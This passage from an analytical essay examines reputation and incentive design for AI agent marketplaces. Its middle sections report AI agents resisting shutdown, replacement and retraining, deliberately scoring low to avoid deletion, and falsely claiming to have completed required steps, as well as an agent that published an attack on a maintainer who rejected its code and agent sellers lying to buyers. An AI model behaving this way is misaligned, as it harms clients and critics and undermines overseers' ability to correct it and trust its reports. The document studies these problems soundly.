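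eBay adopted the detailed ratings in spring 2007. It published only averages, and only after a seller had received at least ten ratings, so sellers could not tell who had given which score. When a buyer left an open negative rating, the seller responded with a negative one 46.8% of the time. When a buyer left a positive open rating but gave the lowest detailed scores, the figure was 0.4%. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed scores left a positive open rating, which suggests that some were still afraid to complain in public.

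RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for software jobs, had already switched to hiding ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. After the change, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, though programmers also received fewer ratings. Marketplaces where AI agents rate their clients would also face the problem of retaliatory ratings, and software could retaliate against every critic within seconds.

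In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that marketplace quality improved. They attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing business, and the rest to sellers providing better service. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, found that making buyers' ratings less strategic increased buyer satisfaction without causing more sellers to leave. They conclude that sellers preferred improving to leaving. The two findings are easier to reconcile if poor sellers lost sales but stayed on the site. Either way, protecting critics improved the market through some mixture of poor sellers losing business and sellers behaving better.

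Making disputes easier to settle can backfire. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) reports on laboratory markets where traders could withdraw negative feedback after a conflict. The traders distorted their ratings strategically, and both trust and trustworthiness fell. An AI agent that could offer to withdraw a bad rating of a client would have a reason to leave one.

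### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets language models work on their own for long periods. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, closed the submission because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers.

The agent responded with a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Mossdorf, in *WTF*, reported that the agent accused Shambaugh of rejecting good code because an AI had written it, and that it called him obsessed with performance. It compared its own 36% speed improvement with one of his, which was 25%. A day later the agent published a second post, admitting that it had "crossed a line" and promising to focus on the work instead of the people, but it left the first post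 online.

The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

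Shambaugh published the agent's personality file in a follow-up to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right, to push back against humans who tried to intimidate it, and not to be "an asshole". It also included an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. The operator had separately told the agent to blog often about its work, so it already had somewhere to publish an attack.

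Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He based this partly on the fact that the code, the attack and the apology all came within one 59-hour stretch of activity. However, the operator's account and the file could both be false, and no full log of the agent's activity is public.

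If the agent did act alone, discrediting a critic after a rejection fits the definition of face-saving. But it had no reputation score to protect and nobody was paying for the code, so the incident doesn't show that reputation taught it to do this. An instruction not to stand down is a simpler explanation, and the agent's model had learned from human text, which contains many quarrels about rejected code. The agent also wasn't denying a mistake, since Shambaugh had turned it away for being an AI. Its complaint that he should judge the code and not the programmer was at least an argument about the policy.

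### Resisting replacement

An agent that cares only about staying in use might sacrifice its image to do so. Fitness-seekers that want to be deployed would behave this way. If an agent cares only about its image, it might accept retirement gracefully. An agent can also resist replacement because it wants to finish its work.

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios in which an agent had to make a decision about itself. A simulated human might ask the agent to shut down, train a successor or report its own fault, then leave the decision to it. The agent could act through simulated tools, and a rule-based check of the tool records showed whether it had taken the necessary step. Two AI judges also assessed its conduct. The study counted any attempt by an agent to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or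 retraining as self-preservation, whatever the motive.

Agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the human never got the outcome they needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this behavior may be mild or even sensible. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human, which the study counts as delay.

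To find out what drives the behavior, Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios with eight kinds of pressure, then reduced one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Telling it that somebody would review its actions made no significant difference. An agent mainly protecting its image should have responded to being reviewed, so this result suggests that something else drove the behavior, at least in these scenarios.

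Agents resisted reporting their own faults more than any other decision except giving up access or computing power. They may have been saving face, but they may also have been avoiding shutdown, since admitting a fault could lead to it. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent had to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, knowing what the report would lead to. Isolating concern for image would require a version in which the report made the agent look bad but had no effect on its future.

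Another comparison more clearly separates the motive to avoid replacement from the motive to look capable. Agents deliberately answered wrongly on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. These agents made themselves look less able in order to stay in use.

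An agent can also protect its position while appearing to cooperate. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. When agents had to evaluate themselves or advise on whether they should be kept, 65% of self-preservation cases were covert. A biased recommendation is hard to detect from tool records because the agent still submits the required document. An owner who asks an agent whether it needs replacing should therefore get a second opinion.

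Many agents seemed to be protecting something other than themselves. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but this rose to 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another comparison, where a cost cut threatened either the agent or an ordinary software tool, agents resisted the tool's removal in 64% of episodes and their own in 51%. Copying the clinic's notes before asking the agent to delete them might remove much of the resistance without changing the agent.

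## Fake ratings and discarded identities

An agent has reason to deny errors and silence critics only if it would lose something when its record suffers. After the client complains about the missing records, the coding agent's owner could escape the bad record by closing the account and registering the same agent under a new name, which is called whitewashing. The owner could also keep the account and bury the complaint under praise from Sybil identities, which are many accounts that one party secretly controls. An agent with an owner like this has little reason to defend its record or earn a good one.

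### What a new name costs

In the earlier example of the honesty condition, cheating saved an agent 30 credits but permanently cost it a premium of 5 per job, a loss worth 45 credits with δ at 0.9. Now suppose the agent can return under a new name and needs four jobs to earn the premium again. It loses only 5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴), or about 15.5 credits. That is less than the 30 it saves, so cheating is profitable even if clients catch every lie.

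To make honesty worthwhile again, clients would have to withhold the premium from newcomers for eleven jobs, which raises the loss to 30.9 credits. They would also have to keep newcomers away from jobs where cheating saves a lot. Otherwise an agent could cheat on its first job under each new name and never rebuild its reputation.

Honest newcomers have to wait just as long. A lasting premium of 5 credits is worth 50 credits counted from an agent's first job, and the wait takes away 34 of them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that this kind of waste is hard to avoid. In their model, a large number of players with limited lifespans meet at random, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. Much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, but no equilibrium can sustain significantly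 more. If a community treated newcomers as well as members with good records, a cheat could return under a new name and lose nothing. If players never made mistakes, they could trust newcomers and deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after a single betrayal, but occasional mistakes would soon force them to carry out the threat.

A fee for each new name could replace part of the wait. In the example, 17 credits on top of the four jobs would be enough to deter cheating. But a fee turns away honest agents that expect to earn less than it costs.

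Some marketplaces give newcomers better terms than this reasoning supports. On EvoMap, newcomers can claim larger bounties than agents whose scores have fallen below 40. Unless EvoMap can tell that two accounts have the same owner, an agent with such a low score would benefit from opening a new account.

### Why a larger reputation can be more tempting

So far the gain from cheating has stayed at 30 credits whatever the agent's record. But a better reputation also brings larger jobs, which can offer more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model reputation as capital with a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Both run from 0 to 1, and each makes the other more valuable. In their numerical examples, the money clients entrust to an agent is proportional to the square root of the product of level and maturity.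 An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 attracts 30% of the maximum, while one with 0.9 for both attracts 90%.

In every round, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes some of the clients' money and starts again with almost no reputation. Suppose clients entrust at most $1,000 a round to one agent. With the paper's standard values, the fee is 6%, a thief gets away with 70%, and a new identity costs $50 to establish and attracts $10 a round. If δ is 0.9 and reputations barely change from round to round, the agent's two options have these present values:

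| Money entrusted each round | Honest work forever | One theft, then honest work under a new name |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $95 |
| $400 | $240 | $235 |
| $600 | $360 | $375 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 |

The agent is honest while its reputation is modest and steals once clients entrust it with more than about $446. It steals even though the reputation of its new identity never grows in this example, so it permanently loses nearly all the reputation it had.

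A larger reputation makes theft more tempting when the share a thief can keep exceeds the fee divided by 1 − δ. In this example, the share is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.06/0.1, or 0.6, so a larger reputation makes theft more tempting. If δ is 0.95 instead, the threshold rises to 1.2, and a larger reputation makes the agent more reliable. A record that keeps a patient agent from stealing can therefore tempt an agent whose owner expects to shut it down soon.

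Gatta and colleagues also consider staking, where an agent deposits money that it forfeits if it steals. If the stake is 10% of the money entrusted, theft brings in $100 less for the agent handling $1,000. The agent also loses what the deposit could have earned elsewhere. If that loss is 3% of the deposit each round, honest work is worth $570 and theft about $555, so the agent stays honest, as do agents with smaller reputations.

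If the deposit could have earned more than 1 − δ per round, a larger stake can make theft relatively more attractive to agents with large reputations. In the model's limiting case, where reputations change slowly, this effect is never strong enough to turn an honest agent into a thief. Agents that remain honest also put less effort into their work as the stake rises, because a better reputation then earns them less.

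Theft is generally more tempting when an agent can keep its name and part of its reputation afterward. Star averages have this problem because they barely move once an agent has a thousand reviews. To make agents fear losing their records, a marketplace needs a way for serious misconduct to outweigh a long history.

The model has not been tried on real agents, and it fits some kinds of cheating better than others. An agent that holds clients' money can steal more as its reputation grows. But if an agent saves the same 30 credits on every job by skipping its tests, a larger premium still makes it more honest.

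### Can a language-model agent have a reputation?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that names that are easy to replace are only part of the problem. They list eight things a reputation system needs: a lasting identity, consistent conduct, repeated dealings, memory, conduct that others can observe, sensitivity to punishment, names that are hard to replace, and onlookers who learn from the punishment. People meet these conditions because each has a body that lasts, suffers and cannot be copied. A language-model agent is made of replaceable parts, such as a model, instructions, tools and stored notes. The paper compares it to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has several distinct identities. A credit score for such a person, they argue, would attach to a name and not to whoever acts under it.

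Ratings attach to an account, but conduct depends on whatever runs behind it. The owner of a five-star coding agent can switch it to a cheaper model overnight and keep the stars. Restaurants also keep their stars when a chef leaves, and diners learn about the change from newer reviews. Giving recent work more weight, as Chishti and colleagues propose, would help with agents too. Hu and colleagues want to go further and tie each identity cryptographically to an exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. But an agent that its owner updates every week would then lose its reputation every week.

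Their claim that agents have no stable character is less convincing as an objection to ratings. New instructions can give the same model a very different persona, and models drift during long conversations. But a score is useful as long as past results help predict future ones, and they often do. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested differed so much in how often they sided with both parties to a dispute that a sample of each model's answers would have predicted the rest fairly well. Ratings would be misleading if an agent behaved well only until it was offered a large enough job, but human sellers can do that too.

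Hu and colleagues also argue that punishment has to hurt. They doubt that a bad rating can change a model's later conduct, because its weights stay the same while it works and its owner can erase its notes. Yang and colleagues found evidence against this, since the AI merchants they studied lied less when they kept a record of what had cost them sales. Memory does matter, but nothing in the experiment required the merchants to suffer. A reputation system can also help clients without teaching the agent anything, by sending the work elsewhere.

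The most serious difficulty is that software is easy to copy. An owner can replace an agent that has a bad reputation with an identical one in seconds, or clone a trusted agent and run the copy under another name. Friedman later proved with Alice Cheng that no useful reputation measure can withstand Sybils (multiple identities controlled by one party) if it treats all identities alike. The proof does not rule out measures that start from a few trusted accounts and work outward from them.

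An obvious reply to this argument is that an agent's owner bears the loss. Owners receive the agent's income, remember its past failures, and can decide to have its work checked. Companies, like agents, have no bodies, but their reputations work because shareholders and employees stand to lose money or jobs. Hu and colleagues accept this for services with an identifiable operator. They object that responsibility becomes unclear when agents hire other agents, and disappears when an agent covers its own expenses and nobody owns it. But this objection is mostly a prediction about how the market will develop, and it gives no reason to think that ratings fail when an owner has something to lose.

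A more immediate weakness in the reply is that owners can hide their identities. The operator in the matplotlib incident remained anonymous even when coming forward. If nobody can connect an owner to their next account, they lose only the old account.

Model developers are easier to find, and most of the agents in one 2025 index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. These developers also have public reputations. But a company whose model runs thousands of agents loses very little when one of them gets a bad rating, and it can reasonably blame the owner's instructions. It would lose more if a marketplace pooled the results of all agents running on the same model.

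The argument therefore works well against ratings in markets where agents can easily take new names and their owners are hidden, but it is too broad as a claim about language models. Hu and colleagues themselves say that reputation worked in Ren and colleagues' simulation because the agents had fixed identities and nobody manipulated the scores.

### Ratings for less than a cent

One open market already lacks both of those conditions. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, went live on January 29, 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of the standard across several blockchains. It uses records from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 13, 2026.

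The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores ratings under the agent's number. Because the owner can transfer the token, a buyer can acquire an agent's existing ratings along with it. The third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on these blockchains. By May, owners had registered 173,473 agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service.

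Any account can rate an agent, even without having hired it, except the account that owns the agent and any account authorized to operate it. An owner can get around this by sending money to a new account and rating the agent from there. A rating is a number with up to two labels, which the rater can choose freely. Some raters score out of 5, others out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry can return a plain average of whichever ratings the reader selects.

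The permitted ratings are so large that a single one can move any agent's average to any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one rating could still shift most agents' averages considerably, because most agents have very few ratings. For example, adding a rating of 100 to two ratings that average 85 raises the average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that one rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. The median cost of submitting that rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

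To look for Sybils, they traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers that shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

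Accounts that share a source of money are suspicious, but they could belong to strangers who withdrew funds from the same exchange. Some of the reviewers' behavior is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found a similar concentration without tracing any money. A single address had submitted 645 of the 980 ratings among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum.

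Not all of this activity looks like an attempt to inflate scores. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 linked accounts submitted 21,863 ratings, and almost three-quarters of them were exactly 70. Where agents there also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the median agent's score by 9 points. Whoever ran the accounts may have just wanted to generate activity. The signs of inflation are clearest on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a listed service. Among those agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points.

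Proof of payment or a link to a task could have separated real clients from fake ones, but at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither. The few proofs that raters supplied did not help, because the registry does not check them. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed payment, the same share as for ratings without any evidence.

Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether false ratings brought agents more work. Their data also do not show AI agents deciding to fake anything. Eighty accounts following identical steps look more like the work of a script someone wrote. Even so, if buyers relied on these scores, they would tend to select agents whose owners were willing to fake ratings, whatever the agents were like.

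According to the standard's specification, averages of unfiltered ratings are vulnerable to Sybils, and others are expected to build better scores from the raw ratings. But a better formula can do little for an agent with no genuine ratings.

### Limiting losses instead of counting praise

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a defence that works without identifying the fake accounts. The system rates an agent by how much money honest agents have been willing to trust it with, rather than by how many accounts praise it. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can cover the full amount.

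Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest one with $10, and no other honest agent trusts it at all. The dishonest agent can create thousands of Sybils that trust one another with millions, but every chain from an honest buyer must pass through one of the two original links. The honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk at any one time. While a payment is pending, the system reserves the trust behind it. A satisfied buyer releases that trust and extends the seller new trust equal to the payment. A complaint permanently destroys the reserved trust.

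The designers choose a few trusted accounts at the start. A new seller pays one of them a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust, so the fee is a monetary version of Friedman and Resnick's dues. Because the system treats the chosen accounts differently from other identities, Cheng and Friedman's proof does not rule it out.

In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities (Sybils), the possible loss under AgentValve stayed the same regardless of their number. The possible loss grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under two other rules, which set payment limits by counting positive ratings or adding up reported sales. This result follows from the design, so the simulation mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

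The system also blocks many honest payments. In a test network of 1,055 accounts built from real Ethereum transfers, the chains of trust could not carry 44% of payments. Even under the loosest limits tested on the search for chains, only half of all payments went through. Nearly all payments went through on a larger, denser artificial network, so the problem should shrink if a market grows. Approving a simple payment cost between 4 and 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, too much for the one-cent payments typical of x402, though a cheaper blockchain would reduce the cost. Attackers can also pose as buyers and make false complaints. If chains can have up to ten links, each dollar an attacker pays could destroy as much as $9 of trust between honest agents.

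AgentValve does nothing about a fault that the client fails to notice. A client that is pleased with the coding agent's function will extend more trust to the agent, even though records are missing. If the client gives no feedback before the deadline, the system frees the reserved trust and the agent can use it again. The limit applies to losses at any one moment, so total losses can keep growing over time.

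If a system like this succeeds, it will make standing harder to fake and therefore more worth defending. An agent will then have a stronger incentive to work honestly, but also to hide a fault from a client, because it could no longer make up for the lost trust by buying good ratings.

### When honest ratings stop informing

Scores can lose their meaning even if every rating comes from a real client. Nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars. Hu and colleagues cite a study of ratings on an online labor market by Filippas, Horton and Golden, who attributed much of the rise in ratings to more lenient standards instead of better work and concluded that such systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance".

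This kind of inflation can reinforce itself. A client can give 4 stars for ordinary work without hurting anyone when the average is 4, but once the average reaches 4.8, the same rating looks like a complaint and may lose the worker jobs. A considerate client therefore gives 5, which pushes the average up a little more. AI raters may add to the inflation, since the judges Gupta and colleagues tested generally became more lenient when they knew the stakes.

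Rating inflation weakens the reward for honest work. If almost everyone has a good score, clients have little reason to pay extra for one. Suppose the premium in the earlier example falls from 5 credits to 3. The agent then risks only 27 credits to gain 30, so it cheats even if it can never change its name.

The closer an agent's average rating is to 5 stars, the more a bad rating lowers it compared with how much a good one raises it. An agent in a market with inflated ratings therefore has less to gain from excellent work and more reason to prevent complaints.

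## Allocation rules that give less reason to defend a standing

A marketplace operator can give agents less reason to hide faults by changing what the score measures, how much more work a higher score brings, or what an agent loses by admitting an error. Researchers have tested language models with complaint-based penalties, warrants and separate rewards for confession. The arguments for allocating work more evenly, using lotteries and protecting agents that report errors still rest on theory or on experience with people.

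### Penalizing only unusual levels of complaint

A platform often can't check a seller's claims, so it has to rely on complaints, and some complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed their penalty for this situation. After each round, a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complained and c sets the overall severity. If D is below τ, the merchant loses nothing. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%. A real platform could estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as mostly honest sellers are the largest group.

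The term with λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. Their value for λ is about 3.6. Suppose c is 1 and 12.5% of buyers complain, five percentage points above the level the platform ignores. A merchant with five stars then loses 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23 of its reputation, or 1.15 stars, while one with 2.5 stars loses 0.7 stars. An honest merchant with the usual 5% of complaints loses nothing.

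Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint. The rule also did better than any alternative on a measure that adds misled buyers to honest merchants' lost sales.

The penalty was less successful at making merchants honest, because they also needed the reminders and lasting memory described earlier. Both are part of the merchant's own software, so a platform can't count on owners to install them. But the penalty still protects buyers from a merchant that learns nothing, because it moves sales to other merchants.

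A perfectly calculating merchant could lie just enough to keep its complaints at 7.5%, which would mislead 2.3% of buyers. When Yang and colleagues told models to try this, they lied far too much and their ratings fell, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. The rule stops working when complaints no longer distinguish lies from honest claims. If misled buyers complain no more than 7.5% of the time, a merchant can lie about everything without losing reputation. The coding agent with the dropped records is in this position, because a client who never notices the missing records never complains. The rule also gives a highly rated agent more reason to prevent complaints, which it can do by flattering clients as well as by doing better work.

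### How a warrant separates true claims from false ones

A warrant is a deposit that a seller forfeits if a specific claim proves false. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, a good product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a poor one costs $2 and sells for $3. A seller can back the claim that a product is good by depositing $8. A buyer who receives a poor product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

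| What the seller does | Profit per item |
|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | 8 − 4 = $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | 3 − 2 = $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good, and loses no deposit | 8 − 2 = $6 |
| Sells a poor product as good with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 |

An honest seller gets the deposit back, so the warrant costs it only the use of the money in the meantime. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p is above one quarter. A cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging, so buyers have good reason to do it and can therefore trust a warranted claim.

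The last step is for buyers to stop paying $8 for products without a warrant. Otherwise a dishonest seller can leave the warrant off and keep the $6.

A warrant works even on a seller's last job, whereas the honesty condition requires the seller to care about future jobs. Warrants also help newcomers, who would otherwise have to wait for a good record. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested warrants with 250 people and found that they limited deception by AI sellers. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), which also reports on 250 participants, estimates that a warrant raised sales almost twice as much as a reputation signal. Warranted products also made their first sale much sooner.

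### Warrants among GPT-4o agents

*Strategic Exploitation* replaced the human buyers with AI agents. In each run, ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Buyers rated each purchase thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sellers could give up a turn to re-enter the market with a clean record. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

In markets without warrants, the researchers also interviewed every seller in every round. The agents did not remember these interviews, so the questions could not affect later trading.

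| Situation described to the seller | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| This is the last round, and your reputation will be deleted | 100% |
| You have many bad reviews and could return under a new identity | 63% |
| The market has just opened, and buyers can't see your history | 43% |
| You could cut prices to build up a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear late, so you could cheat before they catch up | 16% |

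These rates depend partly on how the questions were worded. The question about a new identity described sellers' bad reviews as the result of their own "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not they had cheated anyone. The question about late ratings included a plan to "act dishonestly", which may be why so few chose it, while the question about the last round was only about selling low quality. Cutting prices to win customers isn't dishonest in itself, and sellers in this market couldn't set prices. The sellers' actions are better evidence. They re-entered with a clean record about 11 times per run, and 26% of the items they listed were poor products that they advertised as good.

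The main comparison was between ratings alone and ratings with warrants. The researchers then repeated it while sending sellers messages about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. Each cell in the table gives the result with ratings alone, then the result with warrants added.

| Message to sellers | Poor products sold as good | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
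| None | 46, 14 | $1,234, $1,625 | $776, $1,485 |
| Rising fees | 7, 0 | $1,506, $1,584 | $1,432, $1,584 |
| Price war | 10, 8 | $1,449, $1,530 | $1,351, $1,450 |
| Urgent debt | 10, 1 | $1,543, $1,575 | $1,447, $1,565 |

Both sides did better with warrants in every case. But the experiment did not test ratings fairly, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so a bad rating never cost a seller any money. With a budget of $18 a round, a seller could make nine poor products and earn $54 by lying, or four good ones and earn $16 honestly. A seller that cared only about profit would have lied about everything, yet only 13% of GPT-4o's sales were deceptive in the market with ratings alone.

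The incentives don't explain why warrants reduced lying either. Buyers also bought products without a warrant, so a seller could still earn $6 by lying and leaving the warrant off. The reported profits imply that each of the 14 remaining deceptions earned exactly $6, so no seller lost a deposit on them. The sellers may have responded to their instructions, which used worked examples to show how a false claim under a warrant loses money. If so, warrants reduced lying before anyone enforced them, and the effect might not last once agents learned that they could still sell falsely described products without a warrant.

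The results under pressure are just as hard to interpret. Sellers lied much less after reading messages about debts and price wars than they did without them, the opposite of what one would expect. The messages came through a channel that also let sellers talk to one another, and no version of the market had the channel without the pressure. The messages also didn't change the sellers' actual costs or prices.

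Warrants have limits that could not appear in this market. Somebody has to be able to check the claim, and "returns every record in the file" is easier to check than "well-written code". An agent can also warrant only that its code passes the client's tests and make no claim about the rest.

An agent can also lose credits under a warrant for admitting a fault. Suppose the coding agent staked 50 credits on its function and then discovered the missing records. If there is a 20% chance that the client will notice, staying silent costs the agent 10 credits on average, while confessing costs 50. To make reporting worthwhile, the marketplace would have to return more than 40 credits to a seller that reports a fault before the client notices it.

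### Checking results instead of asking for opinions

If a program decides whether the work is correct, an agent gains nothing by flattering a rater. Fines for wrong answers greatly improved accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. But checks cost money, and an agent can still protect its results by avoiding hard jobs, as the heart surgeons did.

Checking results also doesn't determine whether an agent admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle whose answers a program could check. The models initially admitted failure about two-thirds of the time. Training then rewarded only correct answers. The researchers repeated this training 20 times with one model, changing only the random choices. The share of puzzles solved ended between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged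 from 26% to 90%.

The differences could appear late in training. In the most extreme case, ten copies of a half-trained model ended up admitting between 11% and 88% of their failures, though only the randomness in their later training differed. Models also diverged in their use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When training left it unclear where the phrase belonged, some models came to use it 90% of the time and others never did, but when an explicit marker in the prompt called for it, 19 of 20 models used it perfectly.

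So a model can become less candid even if it isn't rewarded for concealment and has no concern for its standing. A developer who compares only accuracy might choose a less candid version without noticing. The effect isn't universal, since models from the Gemma and Phi families varied much less in smaller tests.

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalizing a model for drifting away from its original behavior on wrong answers. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty cut false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%, and silent failures from 21% to 2%. The model also solved slightly more puzzles, but the smaller models became somewhat worse at their tasks. The method preserves a model's existing honesty about failure, so it can't help a model that hides its failures from the start.

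### Making work depend less on the score

Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik give a reason for flatter allocation in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). If people can manipulate the data behind a decision, the decision-maker should commit to relying on that data less than seems justified.

A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose agents differ in quality and, independently and to the same degree, in how good they are at inflating scores. Each extra point of score brings b extra units of work, and agents inflate their scores in proportion to b, so an agent's score is its quality plus b times its talent for inflation. If the ideal is to match each agent's work to its quality, the average squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term comes from ignoring real differences in quality, and the second from rewarding inflation.

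| Extra work per point (b) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

When the weight on scores, b, is 1, agents inflate their scores so much that the operator might as well ignore them. A weight of 0.68 matches how reliable the scores are, given how much agents inflate them at that weight. But the error is smallest at 0.59, because agents then have less reason to inflate. Scores are more reliable at 0.59, so a weight of 0.74 seems justified and the operator will soon be tempted to adopt it, but raising the weight would bring the inflation back.

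A platform can commit to the lower weight by writing it into its allocation rule. Independent clients can't easily do the same, because each gains by making full use of the scores. Frankel and Kartik also recommend flattening the rule most where manipulation is easiest. In an agent marketplace, that would mean giving a recognisable avatar less weight than a checked result.

Sudden thresholds give an agent more reason to defend its standing. On EvoMap, the coding agent with a score of 66 would lose 1.7 points by withdrawing one faulty piece of work, and with them access to all bounties of ten credits or more. If work were allocated in proportion to score instead, the same loss would reduce the agent's work by only about 2.5%.

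An operator could also assign some jobs by lottery among agents that meet a minimum standard. This would give newcomers a chance to build a record, and results would be easier to compare on jobs that agents didn't choose. But any rule that weakens the link between scores and work also weakens the reason to be honest. In the earlier example, a lie saved an agent 30 credits and put 45 credits of future premiums at risk. If a lottery assigned a fifth of the jobs and those paid no premium, 36 credits would still be at risk, and the agent would do better to be honest. If it assigned two-fifths, only 27 credits would be at risk, and the agent would do better to cheat. Owners could also enter the lottery more than once by creating Sybil identities.

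None of the experiments with language models described so far has varied how steeply work follows a score.

### Letting old results expire

Giving recent work more weight helps keep a long-established agent careful, as explained earlier, but it also changes how admitting a mistake affects the agent's score. Suppose each new rating makes up a tenth of the score and the weights of all older ratings shrink to make room. If an admission leads to a one-star rating, a score of 4.9 falls by 0.39, however many jobs the agent has done. About 0.14 of that drop remains after ten more jobs, and less than 0.02 after 30. In a plain average of many ratings, the drop would be much smaller but would hardly fade.

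Expiry therefore makes an admission less damaging in the long run but more damaging right away. An agent that expects many more jobs can wait for the bad rating to fade, while one that is about to bid for an important contract has more reason to hide the fault. A dishonest agent can wait too. When Yang and colleagues tested a fading record, it let a merchant that had lied recover its reputation. Honest merchants kept 96% of their sales under both the fading record and one based on full history.

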